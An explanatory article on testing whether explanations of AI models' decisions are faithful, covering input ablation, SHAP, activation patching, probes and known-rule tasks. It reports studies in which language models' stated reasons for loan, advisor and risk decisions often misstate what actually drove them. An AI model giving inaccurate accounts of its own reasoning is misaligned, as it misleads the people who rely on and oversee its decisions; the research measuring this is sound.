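# Checking explanations of AI models with feature ablation, activation analysis and tasks whose decision rule is known

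## What it means for an explanation to match what a model computes

An explanation of an AI model's decision is an account of why the model produced that output and not another. Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a large language model, a neural network that produces text. If the bank asks the model why it approved an application, the model might write that the applicant's income comfortably covers the repayments. This is a stated explanation, meaning the reasons a model gives, in words or numbers, for its own decision (also called a "self-explanation" or "self-report"). The model may give these reasons after the decision, or before it as a written chain of reasoning. The bank can also test the model directly by deleting the income figure from the application and checking whether the model still approves the loan. If the bank infers from such changes which inputs mattered, it has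 a perturbation-based explanation.

Neither account necessarily matches what the model computed, so researchers check both by removing parts of the input, reading and editing the numbers inside the network, and using tasks whose decision rule they set themselves.

Most perturbation-based explanations rely on removing input features (pieces of the input, such as the income field). *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 such methods in one framework, including the widely used SHAP and LIME. Each method is defined by how it removes a feature, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the results in a score. Removing a feature is difficult because a model usually needs some value in every field. If income is set to zero, for example, a loan model treats the applicant as having no income, which counts heavily against them, rather than as having an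 unknown income. Some methods therefore average the model's output over values that the field takes elsewhere in the data.

An explanation that matches what a model computes is usually called faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the decision, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that sounds right but is wrong about the model. They also argue that people's ratings cannot measure faithfulness, since anyone who could tell by inspection whether an explanation fits the model would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. A system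 could highlight sensible words whenever the model is right and punctuation marks whenever it is wrong, and its users would make better decisions without learning anything about how the model works.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose judging how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and set of inputs, rather than expecting perfect faithfulness. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it leaves something out, and a determined critic can always find an input where it does not match that process.

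### Two loan programs with the same answers

Two very simple programs show what an explanation can be faithful to. Both decide whether to approve a loan using two facts, whether the applicant's income is high and whether the applicant has a guarantor. The parallel program looks up both facts and approves the loan if at least one is true. The sequential program checks income first, approves the loan immediately if income is high, and checks for a guarantor only if income is low.

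| Income | Guarantor | Answer from both programs | Parallel program reads | Sequential program reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Approve | Income and guarantor | Income only |
| High | No | Approve | Income and guarantor | Income only |
| Low | Yes | Approve | Income and guarantor | Income and guarantor |
| Low | No | Decline | Income and guarantor | Income and guarantor |

The loan programs give the same answer for every possible input, so no test that changes the input and reads the answer can tell them apart. Timing them might, because it measures the process rather than the answer. The programs are only weakly equivalent, which is Zenon Pylyshyn's term, as *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) recounts, for systems that compute the same input–output function. He called systems strongly equivalent when they also use the same algorithm and the same functional architecture.

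Take the applicant in the top row, who has both a high income and a guarantor. Removing one fact at a time changes nothing, because the other still secures the loan, and a naive removal test would conclude that neither mattered. SHAP avoids this by computing Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every combination of the other features. Write *v* for the answer with only the listed facts present, 1 for approve and 0 for decline. The share that goes to income is

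½ [*v*(income) − *v*(nothing)] + ½ [*v*(both) − *v*(guarantor)] = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½,

and by symmetry the guarantor gets the other half. That is a fair summary of how the answer depends on the two facts. It is also the same summary for both programs, although the sequential program never read the guarantor field for this applicant.

Much of the work on testing explanations has assumed that this problem does not arise. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests rely, often without stating it, on what they call the model assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, any method that gives different explanations for two models with identical decisions is unfaithful, so a method that described both loan programs correctly would fail.

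The problem also occurs in small neural networks, for which He, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved an exact version in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. They constructed a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, and a one-way chain with the same input–output behaviour at a fixed delay. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay give no evidence about which network is running, however many trials there are. Recording one unit inside the network does give evidence, and He, Wu and colleagues calculate that this brings the expected odds to 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

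### Reading and editing the inside of a network

Recording a unit in a language model means recording activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes an input. In *PatchLens*, a browser tool that lets non-experts experiment on large models, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain where these numbers come from. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn updates every list, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. The successive lists at one token's position form the residual stream, the model's running state for that token.

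The simplest way to read activations is with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property from them. To look for the guarantor, researchers would run the model on many applications, save the activations at some layer, label each application "guarantor" or "no guarantor", and train the classifier to predict the labels from the activations. High accuracy on new applications means the activations contain the information, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, points out that this doesn't show that the model relies on it. A network that processes the whole application may well carry the guarantor's name through every layer without using it to make the decision.

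A probe finds only properties that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It is a second network that splits an activation *h* into a long list of coefficients *z*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

*h* ≈ *b* + *Dz*

Here *b* is a constant and each column of *D* is a direction in the space of activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations and penalises the use of many coefficients at once, in the hope that each direction will represent something a person can recognise. Such a direction is an internal feature, and so is any single unit that responds to some property of the input. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, warn against inferring too much from a good label. An internal feature may predict a text's sentiment, let researchers steer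 the sentiment of the output, or contribute to the model's own judgement of sentiment, and each of these claims needs its own test.

Finding out what a model uses requires intervening on it. Ablation means removing or neutralising something the model may use and checking whether the output changes. Inside a network, this usually means overwriting some activations with zeros or with their average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average because zero is not a special value for a network. Either replacement can damage several kinds of information at once. For example, the activations for a sentence about the Colosseum also encode that the sentence is in English and that it states a fact about a place.

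Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces activations from one run with those from another. In the version that Lincroft and colleagues use, it takes two prompts and three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. The model continues with "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". The model continues with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one token position insert the activation from the Eiffel Tower run.

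If the third run shifts towards "Paris", the inserted activation carried enough information to distinguish the two landmarks. If it still gives "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere. Researchers repeat the third run for each layer and position to map where the information travels.

The map covers only what differs between the prompts. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so patching between them doesn't reveal which parts of the network handle English. To find those parts, Heimersheim and Nanda would patch from an Italian prompt, "Il Colosseo è dentro". In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) also caution that patching gives evidence of a causal contribution under one particular setup, not a complete account of the model's algorithm.

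Patching a large model takes a lot of compute because there are many places to patch and each needs a separate run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It takes the difference between the two runs' activations at each place and multiplies it by the gradient, which measures how steeply the output responds to a tiny change there. This treats the network as linear near its current state. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says it is unclear how good this approximation is, and describes the method as a way to pick candidates for real interventions.

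"Feature ablation" and "faithfulness" each have more than one meaning. The *Feature Ablation* page in the documentation for Captum, a software library of explanation methods, describes a tool that replaces parts of the input with a baseline value. Captum's LayerFeatureAblation does the same to values inside a layer of the network. Removing the income field from an application and removing an internal feature that responds to income are different experiments and can give different results. Covert and colleagues list a third kind of feature ablation, which trains a separate model without the feature. "Faithfulness" has a narrower meaning in research on circuits, the subsets of a network that carry out a given task. There it measures how well a circuit preserves the model's outputs when researchers replace the signals outside it (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*).

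### What each check adds

Suppose now that a neural network makes the loan decisions, and nobody knows whether it works like the parallel program or the sequential one. Changing the input establishes dependence: the answer responds to income when there is no guarantor, and to the guarantor when income is low. (Formal versions of this test score whether the stated reasons were necessary for the answer and whether they were sufficient.)

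Researchers disagree about whether editing a model's input and comparing its outputs tests faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that it shows only that the model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other, and that the two could come from pathways that share no parameters. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, reply that if a change to the input shifts the output, the model's reasoning does depend on that input in that context. The loan programs suggest that both sides are partly right. An explanation that misstates how a program's output depends on its input is unfaithful, but that dependence is the same in both programs, so an explanation can describe it correctly and still describe the wrong program. Siegel and colleagues themselves think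 that robust measurement may need tests of both inputs and internals.

Activation analysis can show whether a network works like the parallel program or the sequential one, which no input test can do. A researcher can run the network on an applicant with a high income and a guarantor, save the activations that would hold the result of the guarantor check, and insert them into a run on an applicant who has neither. If the network works like the parallel program, the saved result is "yes" and the patched run approves the loan. If it works like the sequential program, the guarantor check never ran, so there is no result to transfer and the patched run declines the loan as before.

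The choice of runs matters because approving an applicant if either fact holds is an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda show that breaking one branch of an OR gate has no effect while the other still works, so knocking out one advantage for an applicant who has both would reveal nothing. A careful experimenter would also run a null control, a matched intervention that carries no information about the guarantor, to measure how much the output changes when any activation is overwritten. A real network has no labelled component for the result of the guarantor check. Finding where that result is represented takes most of the effort, and researchers use probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution patching to do it.

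With a known rule, one that the researchers set themselves, they can mark an explanation right or wrong without first having to trust some other explanation method. How much of the explanation they can check this way depends on how the rule got into the model. Many studies use a trained-in rule, which they teach by fine-tuning (further training) on example decisions without ever putting the rule in the prompt. The examples show the model which answers to give, but not how to compute them. A network that learned from ten thousand decisions by the parallel program could have ended up computing like the sequential one, and the researchers could not tell from its answers.

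Suppose the network explains a loan decision by writing, "I approved because income was high, and I did not need to consider the guarantor." This explanation is correct for the sequential program but false for the parallel one. Even when it is correct, the network may have produced it only because loan officers in its training text write that way. A self-report is grounded when the process it describes causes it, so a report that matches the process is not necessarily grounded.

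### The case for judging stated explanations by their use

Some researchers doubt that the usual tests suit stated explanations at all. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper, call such explanations highly plausible and questionably faithful. A language model has no access to the process that generated its answer, they argue, and prompting it for reasons may alter the decision itself. Their main target, though, is the testing. Perturbation-based tests rest on the model assumption and on two others that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, and they think all three break down for language models:

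- The same model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so identical predictions are a poor guide to identical reasoning.
- Similar inputs are supposed to get similar decisions when the reasoning is similar, yet deleting a comma can change the answer.
- Removal tests suppose that the answer comes from separable parts of the input, while a model may ignore the input and fall back on what it learned in training. It may go on predicting a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has gone.

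Some researchers propose judging explanations by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make better-informed decisions and act on them, rather than by faithfulness alone. A model could put a faithful but technical explanation into plain language, with a verification step to catch distortions. It could also set out the clinical evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Several models could offer competing arguments for a group to discuss. Evaluators would then check whether people made better judgments with the explanations than without them.

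This objection is weaker than it first appears. Herrewijnen and colleagues encourage further study of faithfulness, and they describe actionability as "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it". Their complaints about random variation and stray commas are reasons to repeat each test and to measure how much harmless edits change the answer. The complaint about ignored inputs is more serious, but they concede that if an explanation credits certain words and the answer stays the same without them, that may itself be evidence that the explanation was unfaithful. None of the three complaints applies to patching or to tasks with known rules.

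They also accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Suppose a declined applicant follows the advice in a stated explanation to find a guarantor, then reapplies. If the model gives guarantors no weight, it will decline the application again.

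## Removing parts of the input to test the reasons a model gives

Before a bank tells a declined applicant to find a guarantor, it can add a guarantor to the application and run the model again. Similar edits can test the model's explanation of an approval, but the right edit depends on what the explanation means. "I approved because income was high" could mean that high income was necessary, so the model would have declined the loan if income had been low. It could also mean that high income was sufficient, so the model would have approved the loan whatever else the application contained.

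### Scores for necessity and sufficiency

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, turn both meanings into scores. Call the model *M*, the original input *x* and the original decision *y*. For an input feature *f*, let *x*⁻ be the input with only *f* changed, and let *x*⁺ be the input with *f* kept and the other changeable features removed. Researchers run each edited input *n* times, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and compute

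necessity of *f* = (number of runs in which *M*(*x*⁻) ≠ *y*) / *n*

sufficiency of *f* = (number of runs in which *M*(*x*⁺) = *y*) / *n*

The applicant in the earlier example has both a high income and a guarantor. "Removing" a fact here means setting income to low or the guarantor to none. An "or" rule approves the loan if at least one fact holds, and an "and" rule approves it only if both do.

| Rule | Change income only | Necessity of income | Keep income only | Sufficiency of income |
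|---|---|---|---|---|
| Or | Still approved | 0 | Still approved | 1 |
| And | Declined | 1 | Declined | 0 |

The guarantor gets the same scores as income under each rule. SHAP does not distinguish the two rules for this applicant. It gave each fact ½ under the "or" rule, and income's share under the "and" rule is also ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = ½. Necessity and sufficiency distinguish the two rules, but they cannot distinguish the parallel loan program from the sequential one, because those programs always give the same answers.

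Testing only for necessity would reject a true explanation under the "or" rule. High income was a reason for the approval, but its necessity score is 0 because the guarantor was also enough on its own.

### Removing features together

Removing both facts exposes the redundancy. Write *v* for the model's output, 1 for approve and 0 for decline. The interaction between features *i* and *j* is

*v*(*x*) − *v*(*x* without *i*) − *v*(*x* without *j*) + *v*(*x* without both).

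This equals the sum of the two separate effects minus the effect of removing both features at once. For the applicant with both advantages, the "or" rule gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because removing either feature alone changes nothing, but the applicant loses the loan when both are removed. The "and" rule gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because the applicant loses the loan when either feature is removed, and removing both has no further effect.

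But a negative interaction does not always mean redundancy. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) gives two cases that are easy to restate in terms of loans. Suppose half of all applicants have a high income, half have a guarantor, and the two facts are independent. Suppose also that researchers replace a removed fact with the value from a randomly chosen applicant.

- Under the "or" rule, consider the applicant with both advantages. Either one alone guarantees approval, and a random applicant gets approved three times in four. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25.
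- Under the "and" rule, consider an applicant with a high income and no guarantor, whom the model declines. Replacing the income changes nothing, replacing the missing guarantor gives approval half the time, and a random applicant gets approved one time in four. The interaction is 0 − 0 − 0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25.

In the "or" case the two facts substitute for each other, while in the "and" case income has no effect without a guarantor. Oh calls these relations redundant and gated, and distinguishes them by also measuring the effect of the remaining features without the one being tested. The method compares four inputs: the original, the original with one feature replaced, another applicant given only that feature from the original, and that other applicant unchanged. On trained models whose target function was known, the sign and size of interaction values never distinguished redundant features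 from gated ones. Oh's labels correctly identified about 74% of the redundant cases and 76% of the gated ones. On real datasets, between 45% and 57% of pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels, so features with the same importance score often play different roles.

Testing joint removals takes many more model runs as inputs grow. A form with 18 fields has 153 pairs of fields and 262,144 possible subsets, and a page of text has far more. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids trying them all. The method masks random subsets of an input, records the language model's output each time, and trains a set of small decision trees to predict the output from the list of masked parts. It then extracts the influential combinations from the trees. This works because large combinations that matter usually contain smaller ones that matter too, so the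 trees can build up to the large ones from the smaller ones.

Across four datasets, the trees reproduced the model's outputs on masked inputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a method that scores each part separately. Butler and colleagues call this measure faithfulness, but it covers only the match between outputs. The tree method needs about a tenth as many model calls as its predecessor, *SPEX* (2025), but for an input with 100 parts, where *SPEX* takes around 20,000, explaining one output still takes thousands.

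### Testing a model's top three reasons

Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY used their scores to test stated explanations on two tasks. In the first, a model read 100 synthetic client profiles and recommended one of 13 financial advisors for each. Each profile had 18 fields, such as age, financial goals and investible assets. In the second, the model rated the risk of each of 100 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages from eight categories, including profanity, jailbreak attempts (efforts to get round a model's safety rules) and requests for illegal advice. In both tasks, the model gave its decision and, as its explanation, ranked the three most influential features from a fixed list of names.

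The fixed list of feature names matters because explanations are hard to compare when models use their own words. When the researchers repeated the query, about nine in ten positions in the ranking changed if models named the features themselves, compared with about a quarter if they used the fixed names.

To measure necessity in the advisor task, the researchers changed one field to a very different valid value, such as an income in the bottom bracket instead of the top one. To measure sufficiency, they kept one field and replaced the other 17 with the word "UNKNOWN". In the risk task, they deleted either the passage under test or all the other risky passages. They ran every edited input three times. They counted eight models, but four of these are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort. The others are Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

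| Averages across the eight models | Advisor task | Risk task |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Rank correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An uncited feature beats the weakest cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited feature beats the weakest cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

A rank correlation of 1 means the stated order matches the measured one exactly, and −1 means it is reversed. With three features to rank, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so the advisor results are worse than if every answer contained one such swap. The averages also combine very different scores from different models. In the risk task, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.014 for necessity, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.755 for sufficiency.

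The prompt instructed the models to consider whether the outcome would change if a feature were different (necessity) and whether the feature alone would determine the outcome (sufficiency), but they had to express both answers in one ranking. In the advisor task, the necessity and sufficiency orders of the cited features correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model, so no single ranking could have matched both orders well.

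The high omission rates for the advisor task partly reflect how the test works. Every profile has 15 uncited fields, and the test compares the strongest of these with the weakest of the three cited ones. Each score is based on three runs and can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, so chance will produce some of the omissions. Pawar and colleagues partly attribute the lower rates on the risk task to its prompts having at most four risky passages, which leaves far fewer uncited alternatives. When they compared whole sets of fields in the advisor task, the three cited fields had an average necessity of 0.584, against 0.561 for the three strongest uncited ones. Many recommendations probably depended on several fields about equally, in which case any list of three would leave out something just as important.

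The explanations do much better in aggregate. Across the 18 client fields, those the models cited more often also tended to have higher average necessity (correlation 0.903) and higher average sufficiency (0.808). So the models were good at naming the fields that usually matter and much worse at ranking the ones that mattered for a particular client. General knowledge of financial advice could produce that pattern without any access to the decision being explained. The correlations were lower in the risk task, at 0.690 and 0.500. There the models cited jailbreak attempts most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice influenced their ratings more.

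More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which features to cite. The omissions in this table are cases where an uncited feature had a higher sufficiency score than the weakest cited one.

| Reasoning effort | Omissions, advisor task | Omissions, risk task | Order against necessity, advisor task | Order against sufficiency, advisor task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 25% | 0.194 | 0.288 |
| Low | 60% | 12% | 0.428 | 0.515 |
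| Medium | 48% | 9% | 0.452 | 0.450 |
| High | 40% | 3% | 0.353 | 0.498 |

Omissions fell with each increase in reasoning effort, while the ranking improved with a little reasoning but not consistently after that. Reasoning can also change the decision, so these results could mean that GPT-5.4 described its decisions more accurately at high effort, or that it made decisions that are easier to describe with three features.

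Pawar and colleagues list several limits. Their scores record whether an output changed but not by how much, so a one-point shift in a risk rating counts the same as a jump from 1 to 5. The inputs were synthetic, and the models ran at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness. Because the models were asked for exactly three features, the study did not test how long an explanation should be or whether explanations that models write freely are complete. The researchers also did not assess whether the recommendations were good or whether the explanations helped anyone, and they do not claim to have recovered the models' internal computations.

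### Inferring the reason from past choices

Another way to find the main reason for a decision is to infer it from many earlier decisions. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked language models to choose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The options were drugs, public policies or software. Drugs, for example, were rated on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The model picked an option and named the most important attribute.

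For each model and theme, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to the choices from 400 problems:

log-odds of choosing A = *β*₀ + Σ *β_f* *d_f*

Here *d_f* is A's advantage over B on attribute *f*, from −2 to 2, and the weight *β_f* measures how strongly *f* affects the model's choice. The product *β_f* *d_f* is the attribute's contribution to one choice. The inferred driver is the attribute that contributes most to the chosen side. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety 0.8, and drug A is two levels safer than B but one level less effective. Safety then contributes 1.6 towards A and efficacy 1.2 towards B. If the model picks A, the inferred driver is safety, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

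On 100 new problems per theme, the regressions predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. Giving every attribute equal weight predicted 69.2%, and counting which option won on more attributes predicted 63.4%. The choices therefore followed a fairly regular pattern, but the attribute the model named matched the driver in only 61.0% of cases.

Part of the mismatch comes from cases where the top two attributes contributed almost equally. The stated attribute and the driver disagreed 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap between the top two contributions, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the largest gap. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases, so they were not naming attributes at random.

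A regression only summarises behaviour, so the driver inferred from it could be wrong. To check it, Freedman and Toni edited the inputs in two ways. A "drop" edit removes an attribute. An "equalise" edit sets it to medium for both options, which keeps the usual format but gives the model no reason to prefer either option based on that attribute. They made these edits for three combinations of model and theme, and found 314 cases in which the stated attribute and the inferred driver differed.

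| Edit | Choice changed after editing the inferred driver | Choice changed after editing the stated attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 186 of 314 (59.2%) | 113 of 314 (36.0%) |
| Equalise | 187 of 314 (59.6%) | 96 of 314 (30.6%) |

When the attribute a model stated differed from the one inferred from its behaviour, the inferred attribute more often had the larger effect. Both edits gave similar results, so the gap is unlikely to come from models reacting oddly to a missing line. However, some choices would have changed without any edit to the attributes. Across the study, two responses to the same problem disagreed about the choice roughly 27% of the time when the problem was sampled again or its options or attributes were reordered. By comparison, the 31% to 36% of choices that changed when the stated attribute was edited looks small, but measuring the difference would require rerunning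 the same 314 cases unedited.

Freedman and Toni conclude that the models behave as if they had local priorities but can only partly report them. They treat the driver as a reconstruction rather than ground truth, and their evidence comes from artificial choices between two options. The result also held in a six-attribute task about protecting a hospital from cyberattacks. In that task, the regressions predicted 84.7% and 89.0% of two models' choices, while the stated attributes matched the drivers in 64.4% and 56.0% of cases.

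### Comparing stated effects with SHAP values in credit risk

SHAP is a third measure, and researchers have applied it to real loans. The two-fact example needed the model's answer for only four combinations of facts. A loan application with 21 fields has more than two million combinations, so researchers estimate the Shapley values from a sample. They start with a typical applicant and change the fields to the real applicant's values one at a time, in random order, recording how much each change moves the model's output. A field's SHAP value is its average effect over several orders and several typical applicants.

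*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) did this for three small open models, using loan records from the American lender LendingClub. The models estimated each borrower's probability of repaying. The researchers separately asked the models whether each field would affect the application positively, negatively or not at all. All three answered that a higher ratio of debt to income counts against repayment. But for Gemma-2-9B, the SHAP values at high ratios were positive, meaning that heavy debt raised its estimate of the probability of repayment, contrary to its answer.

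A follow-up, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), measured how common such contradictions are in four models on three tasks: predicting loan repayment, company bankruptcy, and whether a finance worker's licence would lapse. For every numerical field, the researchers correlated its value with its SHAP value. They counted the effect as positive if the correlation was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1 and neutral in between, then compared this with the model's own answer about the field's effect. Guessing among the three options would be right 33% of the time.

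| Model | Agreement when asked for the direction only | Agreement when also asked for a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Each model's average covers 47 fields, so small differences between the averages mean little. Disagreements persisted even among the three most influential fields in each task. AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models were reacting to words in the field names, such as "profit" or "liabilities", and propose replacing the names with neutral labels to reduce this bias.

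The wording of the question supports that suggestion and weakens the result. The prompt gave the models only a field's name and told them to predict its effect on "the classification task". A model could reasonably treat that as a question about finance, not about its own behaviour, and answer it correctly while using the field in the opposite way. The study therefore shows that these models' general statements about a field are unreliable evidence of how they use it. It provides weaker evidence about the explanation a model would give for one particular decision. The models are also small and, by late 2026, old.

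SHAP values can also mislead. AlMarri and colleagues warn that theirs may vary with the choice of typical applicants and the number of orders sampled. Larger samples would require more model calls, and their settings already required about 440 per loan and roughly 1.3 million across the follow-up.

These SHAP values came from the models under test, but *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) compared a language model's explanations with the words that a separate, simpler classifier relied on. When the language model classified a text correctly, its explanation mentioned more of the words supporting that answer and fewer of those against it. As Patil acknowledges, this measures agreement with outside evidence. The language model could have reached its answer in some other way.

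### What takes the place of a removed value

All these tests assume that an edit removes information and does nothing else. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail. An image classifier correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but changed its answer to "healthy" when other parts of the scan were blacked out and the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, the errors tended towards "healthy". A removal test would have counted the blacked-out regions as evidence of a tumour, when the model was in fact reacting to the black squares, which were absent from its training data.

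Text and forms have the same problem. A profile in which 17 of 18 fields read "UNKNOWN" is unlike anything a financial advisor would receive, and a model may treat a missing income as a fact about the client. The sufficiency scores in the advisor task are the most vulnerable to this problem. For necessity, Pawar and colleagues preferred to substitute valid values, and they compared this with using "UNKNOWN" on Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. When they substituted very different values, the average necessity of the first, second and third cited fields was 0.615, 0.438 and 0.322. With "UNKNOWN", it was 0.531, 0.335 and 0.254. The scores were lower but in the same order, so a necessity score means little without a description of the edit used to measure it.

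They also tried very mild edits in the risk task, replacing a risky passage with another from the same category, such as one jailbreak with another. The risk rating still changed about 31% of the time for the first and third cited features and 33% for the second. Since the category stayed the same, these changes reflect wording, severity or random variation. A necessity of 0.3 in this task is therefore weak evidence that the category itself influenced the rating.

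Replacing a feature with a valid value can still make the input implausible. Moving a wealthy client's income to the lowest bracket leaves someone with large assets and almost no earnings. Researchers can instead draw the new income from clients with similar assets, which keeps the profile realistic but changes what the test measures. If income and assets nearly always go together, the new income will be close to the original and income will seem not to matter, even if the model uses only income. Oh tested this kind of sampling on a function with correlated inputs, and it made the method worse at finding which features interacted in the trained models.

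Sridhar and colleagues propose correcting the model's outputs by transforming the raw scores *z* that a classifier gives to each possible answer into *Wz* + *b*. They choose the numbers in *W* and *b* so that the corrected answer for a masked input agrees as closely as possible with the original answer for the intact input. On medical images, text and tables, this correction often matched or beat retraining the whole model. It requires the raw scores, which some companies that sell access to language models do not provide.

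The correction also has drawbacks for checking explanations. It adjusts the model's output towards the original answer even when the mask hides the tumour itself, so it can remove an average bias towards "healthy" but cannot identify which individual changes were artefacts. The resulting importance scores describe the corrected model, while the bank or hospital may be using the uncorrected one.

### Retraining after masking

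An older remedy is to train a model on masked inputs. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") to evaluate methods that rank the parts of an input by importance. Researchers mask the highest-ranked parts of every input in the dataset, train a new model on what remains, and measure its accuracy. They then do the same with randomly chosen parts. If the ranking is good, masking the top parts should lower accuracy more than masking random ones. Because the new model was trained on masked inputs, a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information rather than the unfamiliarity of the masks.

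Plain ROAR can make a correct ranking look wrong when the input contains redundant words. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review that reads "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a model relies on "great" and a method correctly ranks that word first, masking it may not lower accuracy, because the retrained model can learn to use "liked" instead. The paper proposes masking a tenth of the words, retraining, computing the ranking again for the new model, and repeating. The second ranking should then pick out "liked". On an artificial task with four interchangeable features, this recursive version reproduced the correct result and plain ROAR did not.

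Madsen and colleagues applied it to four ranking methods, two types of network and eight datasets. No method was consistently best. Integrated gradients, which needs about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, ranked words better on some tasks and worse on others.

Retraining at every step, with repeats to measure random variation, was practical for the small models of the time, but Madsen and colleagues already expected it to be difficult for large language models. Masking can also reveal the correct label. If a method masks "bad" wherever it signals a negative review, the word remains mainly in positive reviews, and the retrained model can learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Accuracy then rises, which makes the method look less faithful than it is.

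Retraining has a more basic problem as a test of a stated explanation, because it evaluates a type of model on a task, not the particular model that made the decision. If a bank retrained its loan model without the income field, it would learn how well such a model can judge loans without income. The model already screening applications might still depend heavily on income.

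## Known-answer tests for attribution methods and faithfulness metrics

A bank can't directly check an explanation of its existing loan model, because it doesn't already know how the model decides. Researchers therefore test explanation methods on models whose decision rule they set themselves. For example, if a model approves applicants based only on whether they have a high income, an explanation method should attribute its decisions to income and not to other inputs, such as the guarantor.

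Researchers have used known-answer tests on two kinds of tool. Attribution methods, such as SHAP and LIME, score how much each part of an input contributes to the output. Faithfulness metrics score how well a whole explanation, including one written by a model, reflects the decision process. The test results are only as reliable as the claim that the model follows the known rule, and some designs support that claim much better than others. This table orders the designs from least to most certain.

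| How researchers set the rule | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Generate artificial data with a rule and train a model on it | The model may learn another rule that fits the data as well |
| Add a shortcut to real data, such as a mark that predicts the label, and train a model on it | The model may use only part of the mark, or use the real content too |
| Set a network's weights by hand, or compile them from a program | The network follows the rule but may be unlike any trained network |

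### Rules in artificial data

In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, Akhavan Rahnama (2023) describes four artificial tasks from earlier tests of attribution methods. In the first three, each example is a list of ten random numbers, *X*₁ to *X*₁₀, centred on zero. A formula computes a score from some of the numbers, and a higher score makes the label more likely to be 1.

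- **XOR:** the score is *X*₁*X*₂, so the label is usually 1 when the two numbers have the same sign. Neither number predicts anything alone.
- **Orange skin:** the score is *X*₁² + *X*₂² + *X*₃² + *X*₄² − 4. Examples labelled 1 tend to lie far from the centre, like the skin of an orange.
- **Nonlinear additive:** the score is −100 sin(2*X*₁) + 2|*X*₂| + *X*₃ + exp(−*X*₄).
- **Switch:** *X*₁ comes from one of two bell curves, centred on 3 and −3. If it comes from the curve at 3, the orange-skin formula sets the label using *X*₂ to *X*₅. Otherwise the additive formula sets it using *X*₆ to *X*₉.

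Researchers train a model on one of these tasks, apply an attribution method to the model, and check whether the method credits the numbers in the formula and no others.

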